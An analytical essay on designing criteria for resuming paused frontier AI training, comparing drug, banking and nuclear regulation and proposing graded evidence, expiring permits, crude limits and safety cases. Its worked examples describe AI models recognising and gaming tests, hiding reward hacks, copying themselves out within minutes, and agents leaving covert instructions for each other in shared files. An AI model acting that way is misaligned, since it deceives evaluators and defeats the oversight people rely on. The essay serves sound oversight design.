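FirstEnergy lost two years of output from Davis-Besse, but its competitors' reactors did not become more powerful or more dangerous in the meantime. When an AI developer pauses alone, its competitors' models can become both. Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling that delay "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept their pace, a six-week delay would use up between 12 and 23 per cent of that lead, and a two-year pause would last two to four times as long as the lead itself.

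People disagree about how to respond to this arithmetic. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so the United States probably needs an international agreement. Amodei wants to slow progress but considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that it was time to build tools for coordinating the pace "across labs and across countries", Fortune reported. All three positions imply that the losses from a pause depend heavily on who else joins it, unlike the losses from stopping a reactor.

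A pause can also harm the people who would have used the technology. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If that is right, a long pause resembles a delay in approving an effective medicine, and some patients would die waiting. The drug cases are more useful than the nuclear ones for thinking about this harm, because researchers have estimated the years of life gained from early access to drugs. A similar estimate for AI would be much more speculative, and it would have to be weighed against a risk to people who never agreed to bear it.

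A company that resumes AI development too early may not bear the full cost of its mistake. Kierans and colleagues point out that since 1957, US law has capped the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it. The cap secures quick compensation for victims but does not limit the damage. The damage from an AI catastrophe could similarly exceed what its developer could pay.

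Mistaken approvals are hard to correct even for drugs. The FDA's power is greatest before a drug goes on sale and drops significantly afterwards, according to the AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* Doctors and insurers can still refuse to prescribe or pay for a drug that the FDA should not have approved, but AI has few such safeguards. A central bank can lend to banks that run out of cash in a crisis, but Mehta sees no comparable rescue once a misaligned AI system has spread.

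Some AI decisions are easier to reverse, such as OpenAI's decisions about staff access to its long-running model. A company can also stop a training run again, as OpenAI did in September. But it cannot recall a stolen model, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, before the models involved were on sale. Whether a company can reverse a decision to resume depends on what the model can access once work continues.

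### How close is a reactor restart?

Of the three cases, a reactor restart is the most similar to a decision to resume AI development. In both, an organisation has stopped something potentially dangerous, is losing money every week, and must show that it has dealt with the cause. Like the restart checklist, criteria for resuming AI development need both items that inspectors can test and items that require judgement.

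The match is weaker in two respects. First, FirstEnergy needed permission from a regulator with legal power to refuse, while the AI companies that paused in 2026 made their own decisions. Second, the NRC had inspected the reactor that restarted, including its new vessel head, whereas a training run that restarts, like OpenAI's in August, produces a model that nobody has tested. The second difference would remain even if a government took over the decision.

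The nuclear precedent fits safeguards better than alignment. Inspectors can check the monitoring and security around a run before it resumes, and both should still be in place a month later. For alignment, they have to predict the new model's behaviour from evidence about the old one. That is closer to Hamaoka, where the regulator had to rely on simulations of an earthquake that had not happened.

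### Were the cases chosen because they failed?

The heart rhythm drugs, the capital ratios before 2008 and Davis-Besse were chosen at least in part because they are famous failures. They show that a proxy can fail despite a strong correlation, careful regulators and a clean record, but not how often this happens. Anyone who studied only these cases would conclude, without enough evidence, that proxies usually fail.

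Setting each failure beside a measure that did better in the same industry gives a fairer picture:

| | Failed or misled | Did better | A likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Premature heartbeats | Blood pressure | Trials with 500,000 patients and five classes of drug |
| Banks | Risk-weighted capital ratio | Leverage ratio | Total assets are hard to understate |
| Reactors | Green ratings at Davis-Besse | Count of accident precursors | Stable criteria tied to core damage |

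These pairs are hand-picked too, and the leverage ratio was only a moderately good predictor. The pairs suggest that a proxy is more reliable when regulators have tested it against outcomes and companies cannot easily change it without changing the outcome. Both conditions will be hard to meet for catastrophic AI risk.

Other writers have picked the same sectors because they succeeded. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that AI developers should need a regulator's approval before training and again before release, on the model of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. It counts only two deaths in American commercial aviation from 2010 until its publication, at more than ten million flights a year. That record is impressive, but it excludes foreign airlines and therefore the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people in a type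 of aircraft the FAA had certified. Millions of flights a year also reveal most aviation faults quickly, and AI has no equivalent.

*Certified Safe* also treats the FDA as a success, and gives a good reason. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for throat infections after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The FDA's surrogates look poor compared with a long trial that measures survival, but much better than checks of flavour and appearance, so a regulator who rejects an imperfect proxy may end up with a worse one.

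A fairer sample would need a rule for choosing cases. Stein and colleagues came close to using one. They took critical infrastructure sectors with high rates of patenting and picked a typical product or security system in each. But they did not measure whether the auditing worked, so we can't get a failure rate from their sample either.

### Do people pick the analogy that suits them?

In the American debate of 2026, the regulator people proposed as a model for AI tended to match how much power they wanted the government to have. Amodei wanted an equivalent of the FAA that could block a model's release from its first day. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wanted a version of FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) explained that companies would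 submit models 30 days before launch, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks. The White House's departing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, rejected formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Later that month the administration was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA.

This pattern does not prove that anyone chose the conclusion first, since a person who thinks AI is like aviation may sincerely want a strong regulator. But *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) is right that each comparison brings out some features and obscures others. For example, people will think about liability for defects if they regard AI as a product, and about safety rules if they regard it as infrastructure.

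Researchers draw different lessons from the same sectors. *Certified Safe* proposes requiring approval for the base model, the general system on which companies build their products. The AI Now Institute's expert discussion concluded that drug-style approval suits particular applications, where a regulator can test whether a product works as intended. It suggested that financial regulation might be more useful for base models, because nobody can list every possible harm in advance. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that writing a complete set of requirements and finding reliable tests for each are major challenges, so the two sides differ mainly over whether research can overcome them. For now, the AI Now Institute's position is more convincing. A regulator could still require approval for base models, but it would have to rely more on judgement than the FDA usually does.

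Kierans and colleagues regard nuclear power as the most direct parallel for catastrophic risk. They describe three camps on how closely AI should follow older industries. One would transfer existing controls with only minor changes. Another has tested hazard-analysis methods from aviation and medical devices on machine learning, and found that they reveal problems but need continuous monitoring after release. The third, which Kierans and colleagues favour, matches each legal tool to the type of harm it handles best. This approach is the most sensible for resumption criteria because no single industry resembles AI in most of the ways that matter.

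Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Most concern weapons, treaties and international rivalry. Work on domestic safety regulation is newer and more optimistic about adapting nuclear regulators' practices. Critics often object to the comparison because AI is software, changes quickly and is mostly privately controlled. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without supplying a template, since it can also warn people what will not work, and they can sometimes learn from the differences.

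This is a fair defence of studying history, but if similarities and differences both support an analogy, nothing can count against it. A writer can avoid this problem by naming the condition that made a measure work and then checking whether AI meets it. By that test, validation by randomised trial, the best method in the three sectors, is one of the hardest to transfer. Hatz also relays a more basic limit, that nobody can rerun a historical case with a different policy.

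### Was metric displacement really to blame?

Metric displacement played little part in the deaths from heart rhythm drugs. Doctors sincerely believed that suppressing extra beats would save lives. They knew that the drugs could provoke dangerous rhythms in some patients, but did not expect this harm to outweigh the benefit. Confirmatory trials of cancer drugs ran late partly because companies faced few penalties for delay. At Davis-Besse, most of the regulator's staff did not know what wet boric acid could do to steel. Chubu Electric's employees committed fraud while their managers pressed for a restart. Metric displacement played its largest part in banking, but even there four US regulators chose in 2004 to exempt conduits from most capital requirements, and a better formula would not have prevented that choice.

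These causes need different remedies. A harder test does not help an inspector who misunderstands the danger, and a well-chosen measure achieves little if nobody enforces it. AI also has both of these problems, because researchers do not know which evidence of alignment predicts how a later model will behave, and the pauses of 2026 were voluntary.

Another risk is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The AI Now Institute warns that the FDA depends on fees from drug companies and has to submit its budgets to them, which gives the industry leverage. The body that Hassabis proposed would also depend on industry money. Mehta raises the opposite danger, that a government could use safety reporting to spy on developers or coerce them.

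These causes can also reinforce metric displacement. People who understand a hazard can overrule a reassuring number, as the NRC's inspectors did when they questioned FirstEnergy's averaged safety ratings before the restart. Two years earlier, staff who did not understand the corrosion had little to rely on besides the leakage limit. Regulators who assess alignment today are closer to the position of those staff than to that of the inspectors.

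## How could resumption criteria be designed to resist displacement?

Criteria for resuming AI development can be too rigid or too loose. Brundage and colleagues expect rigid audit standards to turn into box-ticking that misses the actual risks, and loose ones to let companies shop around for a favourable opinion. They attribute the trouble with rigid standards partly to Goodhart's law and partly to timing, since traditional standards take years to update while AI capabilities change within months. They would therefore keep the goals of an audit constant and let auditors keep changing the tests. An oversight body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their credentials. It might, for example, have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, then compare the two conclusions.

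Even with good auditors, someone must decide how much evidence is enough when a company asks to restart. Several safeguards, some borrowed from drug, bank and nuclear regulation, could make that decision harder to game.

### Grading the evidence behind each measure

Drug researchers rank surrogate endpoints by how well trials support them, and whoever sets resumption criteria could rank proxy measures the same way. A measure could get an A if researchers have changed it in controlled training runs and the outcome changed with it, a B if the two have only been correlated, and a C if the link is only plausible. A monitor's success against staged attacks might get an A for attacks of that kind, and a low score on a misbehaviour test might get a B. Every measure of catastrophic risk would get a C, because nobody has observed such a catastrophe.

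If tests were graded by how informative they are, a company could not present all its passes as equally informative. But companies would press for high grades, and grades go out of date. Google's model mentioned nearly nine in ten of its hacks until training penalised the mentions, so a good grade for written reasoning should apply only to models trained without such a penalty.

Brundage and colleagues grade the audit instead of the measure. Their four assurance levels describe how far outsiders can trust an auditor's conclusion:

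| Level | Duration | What auditors can detect | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Glaring gaps, and dangers that standard tests reveal | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Sloppiness and cherry-picked results | Long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
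| 4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum and level 2 soon for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. Level 2 might not have exposed Chubu Electric, which cherry-picked its earthquake simulations and concealed this for years. A high level also does not improve a poor measure, since an auditor could establish beyond doubt that a model scored 99 per cent on a test that has little to do with alignment.

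### Permission that lapses

Under accelerated approval, a drug stays on sale until the FDA acts, so a company can profit from a late confirmatory trial. A permission to resume AI training could instead expire after a fixed period, say 30 days, unless the company produced the evidence it had promised, so that delay would cost the company money.

Brundage and colleagues similarly propose audit findings that would lapse when the model or its safety settings changed materially. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as safety culture, once or twice a year, review training runs and incidents as they happen, and monitor the model's behaviour continuously.

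There is no agreement yet on what counts as a material change. If the trigger is a 5 per cent gain in capability, a company could make ten updates of 3 per cent each without a review, and the model would end up 34 per cent more capable. Measuring each change from the version that the auditors approved would prevent this. A harder problem is that reviewers may not dare to stop an expensive run and may keep granting extensions. An expiry date also doesn't help if something irreversible happens before it.

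### A second, cruder limit

A cruder limit can restrict the damage while permission is provisional. The leverage ratio was useful because it did not depend on the risk weights that banks had learned to exploit. An AI equivalent would apply regardless of test scores. For example, agents in training might have no internet access, or the company might have to stop for review after using a set amount of computing power. Mehta suggests controls of this kind, including network isolation, restrictions on tools and limits on how fast a company can deploy a model.

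A crude number is not enough by itself. Mehta also proposes counting the hours that experts spend attacking a model:

weighted hours = Σ(hours × independence × access).

Testing hours are multiplied by 1 if the testers can examine the model's internals and by 0.2 if they can only send it questions. A thousand hours of questions from fully independent testers would count as 200. The total is easy to audit, but a company can raise it by paying for more hours that find nothing. Mehta would discount hours that repeat earlier work, which would again require judgement. A ban on internet access, by contrast, restricts what a model can do even if the testing was useless.

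Crude limits can also fail. Under a cap on computing power, a more efficient training method can still produce a more capable model, and an engineer can leave a network connection open by mistake. Combining two constraints helps only if the same error doesn't defeat both. If the monitoring software and the network barrier depend on the same password, a model that obtains it can get past both.

### Several evaluators and undisclosed tests

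Alaga and Schuett consider letting developers hire different auditors, any of whom could trigger a pause. They expect this to reveal more kinds of failure than a single standard set of tests. The same idea could apply before a restart, with several teams testing one model. The benefit depends on how the teams' verdicts combine. Suppose each team misses a dangerous model 10 per cent of the time, wrongly fails a safe one 10 per cent of the time, and makes its errors independently:

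| Rule | Dangerous model passes | Safe model blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One team decides | 10% | 10% |
| Any of three teams can block | 0.1% | 27% |
| Two of three must agree to block | 2.8% | 2.8% |

If all three teams tend to miss the same problems, the extra teams add cost but little protection. Alaga and Schuett also warn that auditors with different tests will struggle to agree on a common threshold, and that a developer who has fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

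Outside teams are more useful if the company has not seen their tests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work in secure environments where the company can't watch or influence the testing. The company would promise not to keep the test questions or train on them, and auditors could hide marked data among the questions to check later whether it had kept that promise. Auditors would also write down their questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results, so that neither side could change the standard afterwards. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides during such testing, but only on small systems that are not in commercial use.

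This fix addresses companies that train for a known test or discard bad results, but it is less effective against a model that can tell when it is being tested. Keeping a test secret can also hide flaws in its design, so a company needs a chance to correct factual errors before the auditors reach a final conclusion.

### An argument instead of a checklist

A safety case, the kind of structured argument OpenAI's guidelines aim for, starts with the claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The argument then divides that claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence that someone can check.

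*MASSC Issue 3*, a British military manual on safety cases for aircraft, gives an example whose main claim is that an aircraft is acceptably safe for a given operation in a given environment. One supporting claim is that its crews are competent, meaning they are qualified, get enough practice and pass regular assessments. The evidence of practice includes the flying hours allotted to the fleet and the logbooks that record how crews used them. If the allotted hours are too few, the claim about practice fails, and so does every claim that depends on it. The manual also advises against claims that nobody could support. Training units have to fly with unqualified people, so the claim in the example is only that all crew are either qualified or under qualified instruction.

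The main claim in a safety case for a paused AI model might be that another 30 days of training will not let the model cause serious harm outside the company. One supporting claim would be that staff can stop a dangerous action in time. A checklist could record that a monitor is running, that it raises an alert within 30 minutes and that someone is always on call. All three items could be true and staff could still be too late, because the model might need only ten minutes to copy itself elsewhere. A safety case must include an argument that the items together support the claim.

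Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has moved in this direction. For future models, it replaces lists of required controls, which the company found "overly rigid", with a requirement for a strong argument that the risk is low. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally decide whether the company's own argument is good enough. The policy acknowledges that companies may disagree about what makes a good argument, and that third parties would ideally judge every company's argument. It also keeps some conditional promises to delay. For example, if Anthropic develops a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, the company will delay until it can make the argument or loses its lead.

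### How the Nimrod safety case became paperwork

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe, most likely after an overflow during mid-air refuelling. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

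The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work, a team at the Ministry of Defence completed it, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes the result as "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified, and did not tell its customer how many. The list included the fire risk from the hot pipe, as hazard H73, but BAE had not properly assessed it. The ministry's team later rated it "tolerable". QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without reading any of its reports. Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown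 for 30 years.

The safety case method had at least listed the fatal hazard. It failed because people treated the finished document as the goal, which is metric displacement in a process meant to make them think. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) calls this "paper safety" and describes a dozen common faults in military safety cases. Outside consultants wrote them with little help from the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, and very few people at the Nimrod's base knew that its safety case existed. The consultants gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and they argued that an aircraft was safe instead of looking for reasons why it might not be. Auditors checked the process and ignored the substance. An earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases.

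Some of these faults could easily recur in AI. Anthropic's yearly outside review, for example, covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The dissenting report that OpenAI's guidelines require is a better safeguard against self-serving arguments. At least some AI researchers know of the precedent, since *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI, cites the earlier review.

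Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable. He wanted to rename them "risk cases", shorten them and give front-line staff a major role in writing them. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to Haddon-Cave (2009) in *Nimrod Review*. The military manual now calls for independent checks and a new report every year, and ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, lists the Nimrod shortcomings in its guide for inspectors. These changes are sensible, but there is little evidence of how much safety cases reduce accidents. *Safety Cases*, a review of the field, still treated it as an open question which research methods could show whether they work.

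### An item that can block the restart

An AI project could pass every measure and still pose a danger nobody listed. A panel reviewing an AI restart could therefore have the same freedom as the NRC's restart panels to act on a broader concern. After checking the measures and the safety case, the panel would keep the work on hold if it had a specific, well-founded reason to doubt that the work was safe to resume.

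This would give weight to an engineer's unexplained observation, such as the rust-coloured acid at Davis-Besse. It would fail if the panel did not understand what the observation meant, as the NRC's inspector apparently did not. A panel of company staff might also never use its power, while one that opposed the technology might always use it. To limit both problems, the rules could require the panel to publish its reason, name the evidence that would resolve it and reconsider by a fixed date.

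### One pause under two sets of criteria

Suppose a company pauses a training run after its agents break into an outside system, and six weeks later it wants to restart. The first set of criteria requires security at level 3 of RAND's five levels, monitoring of at least 95 per cent of the agents' tasks, and misbehaviour in no more than 1 per cent of cases on a published test. The company meets all three, and its figures are accurate.

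The second set keeps these measures and grades them. It also requires a safety case, limits permission to 30 days, bans internet access, and stops the run for review after it has used a tenth of the planned computing power. Three outside teams run undisclosed tests. Any two teams can block the restart, and so can a panel if it gives a written reason.

| Hidden problem | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
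| The unmonitored tasks are the riskiest ones | Misses it | Safety case should reveal it |
| The model recognises the published test | Misses it | Undisclosed tests probably catch it |
| Agents can use staff passwords, which the security level does not cover | Misses it | Safety case may reveal it, and the internet ban limits the damage |
| The model behaves worse after two more weeks of training | Misses it | Review finds it within 30 days, if the tests can detect it |
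| Agents leave instructions for one another in shared files | Misses it | Caught only if a tester or panel member thinks to look |
| The model behaves well in every test and throughout the 30 days, but not later | Misses it | Misses it, though the limits may reduce the damage |

The monitoring figure is misleading because it counts tasks. The company monitors 950 of its agents' 1,000 daily tasks, but the other 50 are long training tasks that account for 60 per cent of the agents' actions. Coverage is therefore 95 per cent by task and 40 per cent by action. The 95 per cent figure is accurate, but the company would have to justify counting tasks rather than actions in its safety case.

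The test score is misleadingly low, as in the earlier example, where a model that misbehaved 5 per cent of the time scored 1 per cent because it recognised 80 per cent of its tests. Suppose the same model recognises only 20 per cent of the outside teams' tests. It would misbehave in 4 per cent of them, or about 8 times in 200. Each team would have only about a 1 per cent chance of seeing 2 failures or fewer, which would meet the 1 per cent limit. If the model recognised 80 per cent of these tests too, it would probably pass.

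The first set is still useful because it would stop a company with poor security, little monitoring or a model that misbehaves openly from resuming development. A company could probably assemble the evidence in weeks. The second set costs far more, and its advantage over the first depends on having competent testers and panel members.

### The case for criteria that anyone can measure

Critics of these repairs can reasonably argue that the main danger is vague conditions, which will not bind rich and powerful AI companies. If a company promises 95 per cent coverage and delivers 80, an employee can report it and a court can confirm it, whereas a company that promises a convincing safety case can usually find experts who are convinced. The NRC's broad safety principles did not stop it from letting Davis-Besse keep running in 2001. Numerical criteria may also be necessary to get companies to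 take part. Alaga and Schuett think developers might accept an auditor's power to keep them paused only if they trust the auditor, find the tests objective enough and see their main competitors do the same.

Judgement is also vulnerable to capture. Many of the people who understand frontier AI own shares in the companies they would be judging. Brundage and colleagues would bar such people from leading an audit of those companies but let them assist if they disclosed their holdings, because excluding them entirely might leave too few qualified auditors. A regulator with discretion can also approve a product against its advisers' advice, as the FDA did with aducanumab.

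The most serious objection is to criteria that nobody can show have been met, such as reliable alignment in situations a model has never faced. If resuming development depends on proving this, the pause either becomes permanent or lasts until a government or company ends it for political or commercial reasons and drops the other criteria too. Anthropic found no plausible way to protect its models from state-backed hackers in time, and it gave up its promise to pause. People who would welcome a permanent pause should argue openly for a ban instead of writing a criterion that amounts to one.

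These are good reasons to keep measurable criteria, but a company is held to a number only if it cannot rewrite it. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A company can also be held to an accurate number that measures the wrong thing, like the 95 per cent coverage in the example.

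Permission that expires best addresses the fear of a permanent pause, because it lets work resume on evidence that falls short of proof. A ban on internet access addresses the worry about powerful companies, because outsiders can check it and the company has little room to argue. Outside testing still relies on numbers, but the company no longer controls them. The auditors should publish the subject and pass mark of the tests and keep only the tasks secret, because hiding every detail would make it hard for the company to know what it must achieve.

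Grading helps if the criteria require only the best evidence available, but requiring an A for alignment would again set a condition that can't be met. Adding evaluators makes capture harder, but if each one can veto resumption, more than a quarter of safe models stay paused in the example above.

The panel's power to block makes both capture and a permanent pause more likely. Written reasons and a deadline reduce these risks, but someone still has to decide what happens if the panel cannot agree by the deadline. If the block then expires, the company gains by stalling, but if it stands, one unresolved doubt can keep the work paused indefinitely.
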